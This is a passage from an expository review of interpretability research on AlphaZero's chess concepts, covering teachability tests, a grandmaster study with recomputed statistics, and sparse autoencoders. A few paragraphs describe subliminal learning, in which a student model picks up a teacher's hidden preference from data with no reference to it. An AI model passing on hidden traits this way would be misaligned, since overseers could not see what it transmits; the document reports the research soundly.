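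Schut and colleagues offer some evidence that the learning is specific. They built a graph linking related concepts, taught a student one concept, and tested it on five related and five unrelated concepts. The student gained more on the related ones, and they found the same with a second concept. However, the links in the graph depend partly on how often two concepts occur together. Related concepts may therefore have similar-looking prototypes, which would also explain the larger gains.

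### Positions where the concept should not apply

All of a concept's test prototypes are positions where the concept applies, so the test cannot reveal a student that applies it everywhere. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, developed a test that can. They asked language models to explain why one chess move is better than another by writing a motif, a short program that returns true or false for any position. The model sees four positions that follow the better move and four that follow the worse one. The researchers then run its motif on 24 new positions:

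- eight that follow the better move and keep its advantage
- eight that follow the worse move
- eight "nearby negatives", which begin like the first group but include a later mistake that loses the advantage

A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any group. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged only 3.1% when asked for motifs directly. One of its motifs checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. This matched the eight examples but also every nearby negative, so it scored zero. The model's average rose to 29.6% with BinProp, a method in which it first builds a collection of motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then chooses from that collection.

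Nearby negatives, positions that closely resemble a prototype but lack the concept, would also work for the teachability test. One of the prototypes that Schut and colleagues showed to a grandmaster contains a queen sacrifice that works only because Black has a pawn on h6. A student that has learned the concept should prefer the sacrifice when the pawn is on h6 and avoid it when the pawn is on h7. A student that has only learned to favor sacrifices would play it in both cases.

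Press and Golubev also tested whether motifs with higher generalisation scores are more useful to a student much simpler than a neural network. They trained a linear model to predict Stockfish's evaluations from ten motifs alone. Sets of motifs with higher scores produced models that agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two lines was better (a correlation of 0.66). The linear model receives the concepts themselves, so it can't improve by picking up some other similarity between the training positions.

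Researchers could use AlphaZero's vectors to test more directly whether a student has learned the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes teaching people a machine concept and then asking them to predict its value for new examples, such as a new board position. It recommends measuring task performance only when the concept's true value is unavailable. For a concept vector, that value is the score v·z, which researchers can compute for any position. They could ask a student which of two lines scores higher, which would test knowledge of the concept separately from the ability to guess the teacher's move.

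### A student that is an earlier version of its teacher

The student and the teacher have the same architecture, initial random weights and early training. The student may therefore already represent part of the concept, using many of the same neurons, and need only a small change to use it. Teaching the concept to an unrelated network could be much harder.

Research on language models suggests that a chess student could also become more like AlphaZero in general, and so match more of its moves on the test prototypes, without learning anything specific from the training prototypes. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) studies how a student can acquire a trait from its teacher through data unrelated to the trait. It describes earlier work in which Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal and had it generate training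 data with every explicit reference to the animal removed. A student trained on the data still acquired the preference. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, learning from a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, even on unrelated data.

Tang and colleagues used small language models called Pythia to test how much a shared origin matters. In one experiment, students trained on number sequences written by the teacher. When student and teacher came from the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among these was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

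When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of from text it had written, they still picked up the preference, but students that started from the same model as the teacher no longer had a consistent advantage. Schut and colleagues also train on full probabilities, so this experiment is the closer parallel to their work, and it suggests that a shared origin matters less. Language models and animal preferences are very different from chess, though, and the two training procedures differ in other ways.

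The random-position control deals with part of this problem, because both groups of students copy the same teacher and should both drift towards it. But prototypes could still cause a stronger drift than random positions do, which would explain the improvement on random positions. Tang and colleagues used a stricter control in their full-probability experiments, comparing each student with one that had learned from a placebo teacher, a copy of the same model without the preference. The chess equivalent, a network as strong as AlphaZero that lacks one concept, would be hard to build.

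An easier option would be to train a second network from different random weights, pick a checkpoint that agrees with AlphaZero on less than 20% of the prototypes, and repeat the test with that checkpoint as the student. If it benefited as much from the prototypes as the original student did, a training history shared with AlphaZero could not be the reason. The result would also be more relevant to human learners, who have no training in common with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues caution that the concepts teachable to a network may not be the ones teachable to people.

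Using several students would also reduce the risk of rejecting a good chess concept, since a single student may fail to learn it because that student learns poorly. Tang and colleagues found that checkpoints differ in how well they learn. One Pythia checkpoint learned little from any teacher, although later checkpoints learned well from the number sequences it generated.

### Later experiments with unrelated students

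Some later experiments have transferred concepts between networks with less in common. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) used an image classifier as the teacher and two smaller networks as students, one with a different type of architecture. The researchers extracted concepts from the teacher and trained the students to organise them in the same way. Unlike in the chess test, they then examined the students' activations to see whether they could recover concepts, including some from separately extracted sets not used in the training. The training improved recovery, and the students classified images at least as accurately as before. But the students were explicitly trained to match the structure of the teacher's concepts, so the experiment does not show that examples alone would be enough.

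Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, tried to move concepts between three agents that play Go on a 7 × 7 board. The agents learned by different methods and started from different random weights. Pravetz sorted each agent's activations into 64 clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and matched clusters between agents. One agent then used another's policy for the matching cluster, with no further training. In two of the six pairings, the resulting player won 69.5% and 76.4% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

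These win rates are weak evidence that concepts transferred between the agents. Matching the clusters at random gave an average win rate of 48.4%, with results ranging from 0% to 96%. Another matching method gave a win rate of 97.2% by assigning every cluster to the same counterpart, which made the player's policy the same for every position. Success depended on the strength of the first agent, and the similarity of the matched clusters did not predict it. A student can therefore do well at a task without learning the concept the researchers meant to teach.

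## Teaching machine-found concepts to chess grandmasters

Every strong player may already know a concept that a weak network can learn. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to remove concepts that also appear in human games before involving any people. Their search had favoured ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, but grandmasters may already know some of those ideas.

To test whether a concept was new, the researchers numerically compared how AlphaZero's network represents its own games with how it represents human games. They did not ask experts to judge novelty because their method produces no description of a concept. They also argue that any description would resemble existing ideas, since words come from existing ideas.

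### What the ranks show

Schut and colleagues had already used this comparison to choose the layers for their search. They put the activations from each set of 17,184 positions into a matrix with one row per position and one column per neuron. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) has rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the other two.

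| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games at layer 19, or about 5%, and 227 more at layer 23. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, called the rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. AlphaZero's games are longer and might contain more kinds of position, so they also compared the ranks of the inputs. These were nearly equal, which they took as evidence against this explanation.

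The input check can miss differences in how pieces are arranged. Suppose the input has two numbers, each of which is 1 when a particular piece stands on a particular square. Human games contain the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), while AlphaZero's games also contain (1, 1). Both sets of inputs have rank 2. But a neuron that responds only when both pieces are in place gives AlphaZero's games an extra direction in the next layer, even if the network has learned nothing about how to play such positions. Running the same positions through an untrained network would show how much of the gap comes from unusual arrangements alone.

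A higher rank also doesn't mean that AlphaZero's directions include all the human ones. The two ranks at layer 19 add up to 16,126, which is less than 16,384, so the two sets could have no directions in common. Stacking the two matrices and computing the rank of the result would show how much they overlap. If the combined rank were 9,000, for example, 1,143 directions would be found only in AlphaZero's games and 731 only in human games. The article's main text doesn't give the combined rank.

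The ranks are a reasonable guide to which layers to search. They are much weaker evidence for "superhuman knowledge", though Schut and colleagues also use them that way.

### The novelty score

To test a single concept, Schut and colleagues measured how well each set of games could rebuild its vector. They used singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in a set of activations and orders them by how much of the activations they account for. Call the first k directions from human games h₁ to hₖ and those from AlphaZero's games a₁ to aₖ. The novelty score of a concept vector v is then

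min over β of ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ‖ − min over γ of ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢaᵢ‖

Each term is the error left after the best possible reconstruction from k directions. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reconstruct the vector more accurately.

The article's formula takes these directions from the wrong matrix. It decomposes the activations as Z = UΣVᵀ and uses the columns of U. The rows of Z are positions, so each column of U has 17,184 entries, one per position. A concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384 entries, one per neuron, so the subtraction is impossible. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, have the correct length. The columns of U would be correct if the rows of Z were neurons. This is probably only a notation error, since code that followed the printed formula would have stopped with an error.

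Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the best coefficient for each one is its inner product with v, and the squared error is ‖v‖² minus the sum of the squared inner products. For example, the vector v = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. If the first human direction is (1, 0), it captures 0.36 of the squared length and leaves an error of √0.64 = 0.8. If AlphaZero's first direction is (0, 1), it captures 0.64 and leaves an error of √0.36 = 0.6. The novelty score for k = 1 is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

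Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions, k, that they tried. They did not use all the available directions because AlphaZero's higher rank would have given it an advantage. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The 73% pass rate is hard to judge without a baseline. The concept vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so they put their weight on neurons that vary in those games. AlphaZero's directions may therefore reconstruct them better whether or not the concept is new. A fair baseline would be the pass rate of vectors extracted by the same procedure from positions in human games. The test also passes any concept that scores above zero, however small the score.

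The score also can't detect novelty that comes from combining familiar concepts. If human games span the directions for two concepts, they also span the sum of those directions, even if no human has ever combined the concepts. Yet Schut and colleagues describe many of their concepts as known ideas combined in unusual ways.

### The three phases of the study

The participants were four grandmasters, whom Schut and colleagues describe as "all former or current world chess champions". The article doesn't name them, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Nobody has published which grandmaster got which score.

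Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The puzzles were prototypes of the concepts. In phase 1, the grandmasters chose a move for each puzzle and explained their choice. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with the continuations that AlphaZero's search selected. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to phase 1 or phase 3 at random and never told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept.

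Schut and colleagues gave no verbal explanations in Phase 2, because generated explanations can go wrong and chess players are used to learning from themed puzzles. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts the repeated set twice, so each grandmaster saw only about 24 to 32 different positions. Every grandmaster had a different set of concepts, because the researchers could not tell in advance which ones people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible.

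| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. The article gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6%, which would be right for 7 out of 16 but not for 7 out of 15. Nearly half of the total gain came from the first grandmaster, who had solved nothing in phase 1.

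### Recomputing the standard error

Across the 13 concepts, Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much the average would typically vary if they repeated the study with other concepts. The average matches the table, since 11 more correct answers over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error is inconsistent with the other results.

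Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and the changes add up to 11. The least spread-out set of changes that fits these facts has five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so

sum of squared deviations from the average = 25 − 11²/13 ≈ 15.7
standard deviation = √(15.7/12) ≈ 1.14
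standard error = 1.14/√13 ≈ 0.32

Every other possibility has a wider spread, so the true figure is at least 0.32. The reported 0.12 would require the 13 changes to be nearly identical, which is impossible if some concepts improved and others got worse.

With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.54 puzzles out of four. With a standard error of 0.12, the gain would be seven standard errors above zero, which would rule out chance. The 0.32 figure is itself the best case. If one concept had gained four puzzles and another had lost two, the standard error would be at least 0.42 and the interval would include zero. A cruder test counts only the direction of each change. Scores improved for eight of the ten concepts that changed, and ten coin flips would give a split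 at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

The results still favour a real improvement, but they can't establish one with any confidence or measure its size. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

For one concept, the grandmaster solved none of four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. In one of the phase 1 puzzles, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White's ninth move, putting a bishop on the square e3 (columns are lettered a to h from White's left, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side). This natural move brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, moving the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal.

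Moving the bishop to g5 invites Black to attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. If Black does, White retreats the bishop to e3, the square the grandmaster originally chose. White has then made two bishop moves and Black one pawn move, so it is Black's turn, just as it would have been after the grandmaster's move. The only difference in the position is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

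AlphaZero's main line shows why the pawn matters:

- Black castles, tucking the king away behind its pawns.
- White's knight captures Black's knight on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn.
- Black moves the other knight to g4. This uncovers an attack on the queen by the black bishop behind it.
- White ignores the threat and captures the knight with a pawn.
- Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

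White has given up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. Players usually count a queen as nine points, a knight or bishop as three, and a pawn as one, so White is down two points in the exchange. According to Schut and colleagues, White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on h7.

Provoking a pawn move is a well-known idea, but the grandmaster was surprised to see it prepare a queen sacrifice that wins nothing back immediately, after which White continues developing pieces.

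The second published puzzle for this concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, and in one line sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king five moves later to open the position. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". In both puzzles, a modest move improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical patterns and the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, but concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

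Their description is loose enough to fit many strong moves. The rise from zero to two could also have happened by chance. The grandmasters solved 36% of all puzzles over the two phases. If every puzzle had this chance of being solved in both phases, with no learning, about one concept in 13 would still go from zero to at least two.

The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described an AlphaZero solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These remarks suggest that the moves were good and unfamiliar, but they give little evidence of whether the players saw a common idea behind several puzzles.

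### Relating the concept to known ones

Since the two positions do not make the concept clear, Schut and colleagues looked for how it relates to concepts that already have names. They fitted a graph in which each node is a vector for either one of AlphaZero's concepts or a human concept from Stockfish or the strategic puzzles. The links are directed, and each is weighted by how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

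The concept behind 9.Bg5 has a positive link to White's space (roughly, how much of the board White controls), while space has a negative link to the concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the plan aims to gain space, which is easier when White starts with little. The concept also has positive links to and from recapturing, which they attribute to the plan winning back material in later moves.

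These interpretations are plausible, but they were made after the result was known. A positive link from space to the concept could also have been explained, by saying that White needs space to carry out the plan. Recapturing is common in almost any line with sacrifices and exchanges. A firmer test would check the interpretation on new positions, for example by computing Stockfish's measure of space before and after the plan in each prototype. If the plan is about space, the measure should rise more than it does in equally strong plans from other positions.

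The graph can be used to describe a concept only through its neighbouring human concepts. Schut and colleagues criticise earlier work for viewing machine knowledge through a human vocabulary, but they have to do the same here. A concept unrelated to anything people know would have no informative links.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Even if the improvement from phase 1 to phase 3 is real, the grandmasters may not have learned the concepts. In phase 1 they missed AlphaZero's move three times out of four, and in phase 2 they saw what they had missed. A player could conclude that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles and look for a less obvious one in phase 3. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but argue that top players are probably less susceptible to it than weaker players because they routinely look for hidden ideas.

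The reply is reasonable for ordinary chess, where a strange move is usually bad and even a grandmaster must choose which ones to examine. But the researchers selected these puzzles by a process that favours moves people wouldn't expect, and knowing this would help a player of any strength.

A control group like the one for the student networks would separate priming from learning. Half of the participants would study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions in phase 2, and everyone would then solve the same prototypes. Since there were only four world-class players, another option would be to include puzzles from an untaught concept in phases 1 and 3. If a player improved as much on those as on the puzzles from the taught concept, the concept shown in phase 2 would not be the reason.

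Such a control would also show whether concept vectors add anything to the other ways people learn from strong programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, introduced creative new moves. Those players learned from whole games and from analysing with programs. The grandmaster study doesn't show whether players learn more from prototypes than from spending the same amount of time on AlphaZero's games.

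Puzzle difficulty is a smaller worry than priming. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other. But Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random, so differences in difficulty should raise the measured change about as often as they lower it. The recomputed standard error already includes this noise because it is based on the spread of the 13 changes. Priming pushes all the scores upwards, so it can't be detected from a standard error.

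A separate problem is that the scoring counts only AlphaZero's move as correct. A grandmaster gets no credit for an equally good move, but gets full credit for guessing AlphaZero's move without understanding it. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero and humans also play for different purposes. AlphaZero plays for the best result against perfect replies, while a human may prefer a move that sets difficult problems for a tired or weaker opponent. Measuring how much each chosen move worsens the player's position would be fairer. Outsiders can't rescore the original answers, which remain private, but they could repeat the experiment with more players and better scoring because Schut and colleagues have published all the prototypes.

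*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers another explanation for the failures in phase 1. Its author suspects that grandmasters often know the relevant idea and even notice it, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. The puzzle with 9.Bg5 fits this well. Any grandmaster knows that a bishop on g5 can provoke a pawn to h6, but it is hard to see that this one pawn decides whether a queen sacrifice four moves later wins or loses. If so, the grandmasters lacked AlphaZero's calculation rather than its concepts. Phase 2 could still have helped by showing them which lines to calculate, which is arguably a large part of what a chess concept is for.

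Lomasov and colleagues note that the whole analysis used standard chess positions, so the results don't show whether players could use the concepts in games where the pieces start on different squares.

### Teaching through dialogue

In phase 2 the grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask about any others. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own move against AlphaZero, whose reply would show them why their choice fails. They also think that more time might have produced deeper learning.

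*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further, proposing that a language model should teach people its own concepts through conversation, keeping track of what each learner knows and where they are confused. Been Kim, who also worked on the grandmaster study, is a co-author. The paper's chess example is a hypothetical AlphaZero built on a language model. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow positional play, it would design puzzles at the edge of the player's ability, answer questions and introduce the new concept step by step. The paper describes no experiment with human learners.

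Such a tutor would need a name for a concept that people don't have. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to create a name, which is to add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector on examples of the concept. The model can then describe the word in ordinary language. It described a word trained on incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

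Hewitt and colleagues check a description by putting it in the model's prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model still produces the concept. Some descriptions passed even though they seemed unrelated to the concept. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms", because they affect the model's behaviour in the same way but mean something different to people. A description that passes the test can therefore still be useless for teaching a grandmaster. AlphaZero also doesn't use language, so somebody would first have to connect its concepts to a language model.

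Dialogue would make the evidence harder to interpret. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation would depend on the path each conversation took, making it difficult to reproduce a result or compare two learners. A model's fluent account of its reasons may also have little to do with the computation that produced its answer. The moves shown in phase 2 avoid this second problem because, although they may be hard to understand, they are the moves that AlphaZero's search selected.

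*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* accepts much of this. It says that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and that the method is a poor choice for detecting a deceptive model. It suggests ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check, and using language models as stand-in students during development. A stand-in might well accept a synonym that only machines understand, so the final test would still need human learners.

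### How people pass on a machine's strategy

A later, larger experiment included the control group that the grandmaster study lacked, though it used a much simpler task. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,155 people online to play a game on a network of connected nodes. Each player made ten moves, each of which gained or lost a fixed number of points. Players who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to take three 50-point losses early on to reach connections worth 400 points each, for a maximum of 2,650.

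A small reinforcement learning program found this strategy in about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks. The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were copies of the program. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves and copied them, then tried to solve the same networks alone. People knew that some players might be machines but not which ones, and they received no explanations. The solutions they later recorded for the next generation were all for networks they hadn't seen before.

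In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, people in the next generation learned it every time. Nine of the 15 populations still had it in the last generation, when the machines had been gone for four generations. Over the four generations that learned from others, people in the populations with machines scored about 309 points more on average. About 30% to 50% of them described the idea of accepting losses when asked to write down their strategy, though nobody had put it into words for them.

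This is good evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar strategy from a machine's moves alone and apply it to new cases. It also avoids the scoring problem in the chess study, because players' scores didn't depend on matching the machine's moves. Brinkmann and colleagues measured agreement with the machine separately, and it also rose.

However, the task was designed to make this possible. The researchers excluded networks on which the short-sighted strategy did better than one that sought out losses. The loss-seeking strategy can be stated in one sentence, and its advantage shows in the scores. In a computer simulation, strategies failed to persist when they were hard to pass on or when noisy rewards made it hard to tell who was doing well. Pilot experiments showed that the range of suitable strategies is narrow, because people found the easy ones without help from machines and couldn't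 learn or pass on those that required long, exact sequences of moves.

Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that testing whether one AI can teach a strategy to another, as Schut and colleagues did, could help find machine strategies that people can learn. The line after 9.Bg5 is a demanding case by their criteria because it requires several exact moves, its value depends on the position of one pawn, and the player who follows it gives up a queen long before the advantage shows in the result.

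## Sparse autoencoder dictionaries

Schut and colleagues look for one concept at a time, starting each search from a particular choice that AlphaZero made. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require such a starting point. It learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations from one layer, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Researchers then examine the directions to see which concepts they represent.

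### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a code f, a list with one number per dictionary feature, most of them zero. The decoder turns the code back into an approximate copy of the activation, x̂. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, describe the standard version, which in simplified notation is

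f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)
x̂ = Df + b

Each row of the matrix E holds one feature's encoder weights, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction in latent space. The biases a and b are constants that the SAE also learns. A dictionary usually has several times as many features as the layer has neurons. For example, Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features on activations with 512 coordinates.

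Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average, over all the activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the L1 norm of the code multiplied by λ. A larger λ produces more zeros and a rougher copy. (Karvonen and colleagues use the length of the error instead of its square, which makes little difference to the idea.)

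Every column of D must have length 1. Otherwise, an SAE could halve its penalty by halving every number in the code and doubling the length of every column, without changing the reconstruction. A margin prevents a similar problem in the concept-vector program.

### One activation in a small dictionary

Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b be zero and let the encoder compute

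f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)
f₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

For the activation (3, 4), the three scores before ReLU are −1, −2 and 5, so the code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect copy. The code (3, 4, 0) would also give a perfect copy, but its L1 norm is 7 instead of 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 for the first code and 0.7 for the second.

The activation (4, 4) is reconstructed less accurately. Its scores are 0, −4 and 6, and the decoder returns (3.6, 4.8), giving a squared error of 0.8 and a loss of 1.4. The code (1, 0, 5) would reconstruct the activation exactly, with a loss of 0.6. The encoder doesn't find this code because it calculates each feature from a single weighted sum and never compares alternative codes. Training reduces such errors on average, but an encoder this simple cannot find the best code for every activation.

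The penalty also makes the numbers in the code too small, which researchers call shrinkage. For the activation (3, 4), lowering f₃ from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty.

### Variants that control the number of active features

Karvonen and colleagues compared two remedies for shrinkage. A gated SAE computes which features are active separately from how strong they are, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first computation. The other remedy, p-annealing, penalises the sum of fᵖ and gradually lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty is 1.38 for the code (0, 0, 5) and 2.57 for (3, 4, 0), so it is close to a count of active features.

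A Top-K SAE directly limits the number of active features. For each input, it gives a zero to every feature whose score is not among the k highest, and also to any of those k with a negative score (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*). Its loss is the reconstruction error alone, so no penalty shrinks the activations of the chosen features. But a feature with a positive score is set to zero if k other features score higher. The limit is also the same for every input, however complicated the chess position. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number of active features across a batch of inputs.

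Researchers call this average number the L0 of an SAE, whichever variant they use.

### How an SAE differs from a sparse concept vector

| | Sparse concept vector | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What is sparse | The vector, which uses few neurons | The code for each activation, which uses few features; a feature's direction can involve every neuron |
| Data needed | Pairs of positions or lines of play where one should score higher; about ten pairs can be enough for a chess piece | Unlabelled activations, often hundreds of millions |
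| Question posed in advance | Yes, such as why AlphaZero preferred one line to another | No |
| Number of concepts | One per optimisation | Thousands of candidates at once |
| What counts as success | The vector ranks new pairs correctly, and a student improves after training on its prototypes | A few active features rebuild each activation accurately; researchers check what the features mean afterwards |

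An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, because researchers don't have to specify a question in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes this use its main recommendation. But nothing steers the dictionary towards interesting concepts. Many of the features that Karvonen and colleagues found in their game-playing networks only reflected surface properties of the input, such as whether a certain symbol appeared in the list of moves.

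### Whether a sparse code gives minimal concepts

Sparsity is also the reason to hope that an SAE's features are minimal, but the argument differs from the one for concept vectors. Suppose the training data include birds on branches, birds in flight and bare branches. A dictionary with one feature for birds and another for branches can describe every image with one or two active features. A single "bird on a branch" feature would need a correction whenever a bird or a branch appeared alone. A researcher fitting a concept vector has to think of supplying birds without branches, whereas a large unlabelled collection probably contains them already.

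However, sparse autoencoders cannot separate features that always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also points out. Merging them even lowers the sparsity penalty. If two features are at right angles and each is active at strength 1, listing them separately in the dictionary gives a penalty of 2. A single direction halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of only 1.41.

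Sparsity can also produce the wrong features when the data do contain each concept on its own.

**Splitting.** An SAE may replace one concept with several narrower ones. Suppose a network represents a knight outpost (a knight on a protected advanced square) as (1, 0.3) on one side of the board and (1, −0.3) on the other. A general outpost feature in the direction (1, 0) needs a second feature to supply the 0.3, for a total penalty of 1.3. If each side has its own feature, that feature can rebuild its case alone, for a penalty of 1.04. The penalty therefore favours the separate features, and no feature represents outposts in general. Each narrow feature may be a good concept, but someone who studied only one would learn about outposts on only one side of the board.

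The opposite can also happen, when a concept appears only where several broad features overlap. In one SAE that Zhang and colleagues trained on image data, the best single feature detected tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 score of 0.446. Requiring five features to be active together raised the score to 0.768. Across 15 image and text concepts, combinations of features worked better than single features for 13 in ReLU SAEs. But a single feature from a Top-K SAE gave the best overall result for 12 of the 15.

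**Absorption.** A specific feature can also take over part of a general one. Suppose one feature represents "a rook attacks a piece" and a second, whose direction is at right angles to the first, represents "the attacked piece is the queen". A rook attacking a queen activates both, with a sparsity penalty of 2. If the second feature's direction moves to halfway between the two, that feature can reconstruct the whole activation alone, with a penalty of 1.41. The general feature then stays inactive whenever a rook attacks a queen.

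*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this saving arises for a family of SAEs ranging from no absorption to full absorption. As absorption increases, the sparsity penalty falls while reconstruction stays perfect, so reconstruction error can't be used to detect absorption. A researcher looking at the general feature's strongest examples would see rooks attacking knights, bishops and pawns and would probably call it a rook-attack feature, but prototypes chosen with it would leave out every attack on a queen.

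Top-K SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees one of their k places. Zhang and colleagues examined a Top-K SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Its feature for words beginning with "s" failed to activate on 682 such words, and 306 of those activated a feature for "st" instead. In most of the 682 cases, the general feature still had a positive score, but k others scored higher. The "st" feature also responded to "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s", so absorption here was more an overlap between the two features than a complete replacement of one by the other.

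### Choosing the wrong level of sparsity

An SAE whose codes are too sparse can learn mixtures of features instead of minimal ones, so researchers cannot simply allow as few active features as the reconstruction error permits. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates this on toy data with a known set of features, of which 11 were active on an average input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. One with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features together, which affected every feature in its dictionary. One with an L0 of 18 also learned some mixtures, but many of its features were still correct.

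The mixing happens because a code with too few active entries has to leave out features that are present. The SAE can reduce the resulting error by adding a little of each missing feature to the directions of features that usually occur with it. If two features tend not to occur together, each direction instead picks up a negative amount of the other feature. In both cases the code looks sparse, but its learned features contain parts of other features.

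Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real network. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight types of SAE on a network that plays Othello. With each type at its own default settings, the average number of active features ranged from 32.5 to 1,808.

Allowing more active features reduces absorption, but it also makes general features too broad. As Zhang and colleagues increased L0, the chance that a general feature was active when a related specific feature was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. At first this reflected less absorption, but by the end the general features were responding to several unrelated things.

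### Curved concepts

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, but some concepts vary continuously along a curve or around a ring. The days of the week may be an example, although *Spokes, not a Ring* disputes this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls such a curved set of values a "manifold" and describes three ways a dictionary can represent one.

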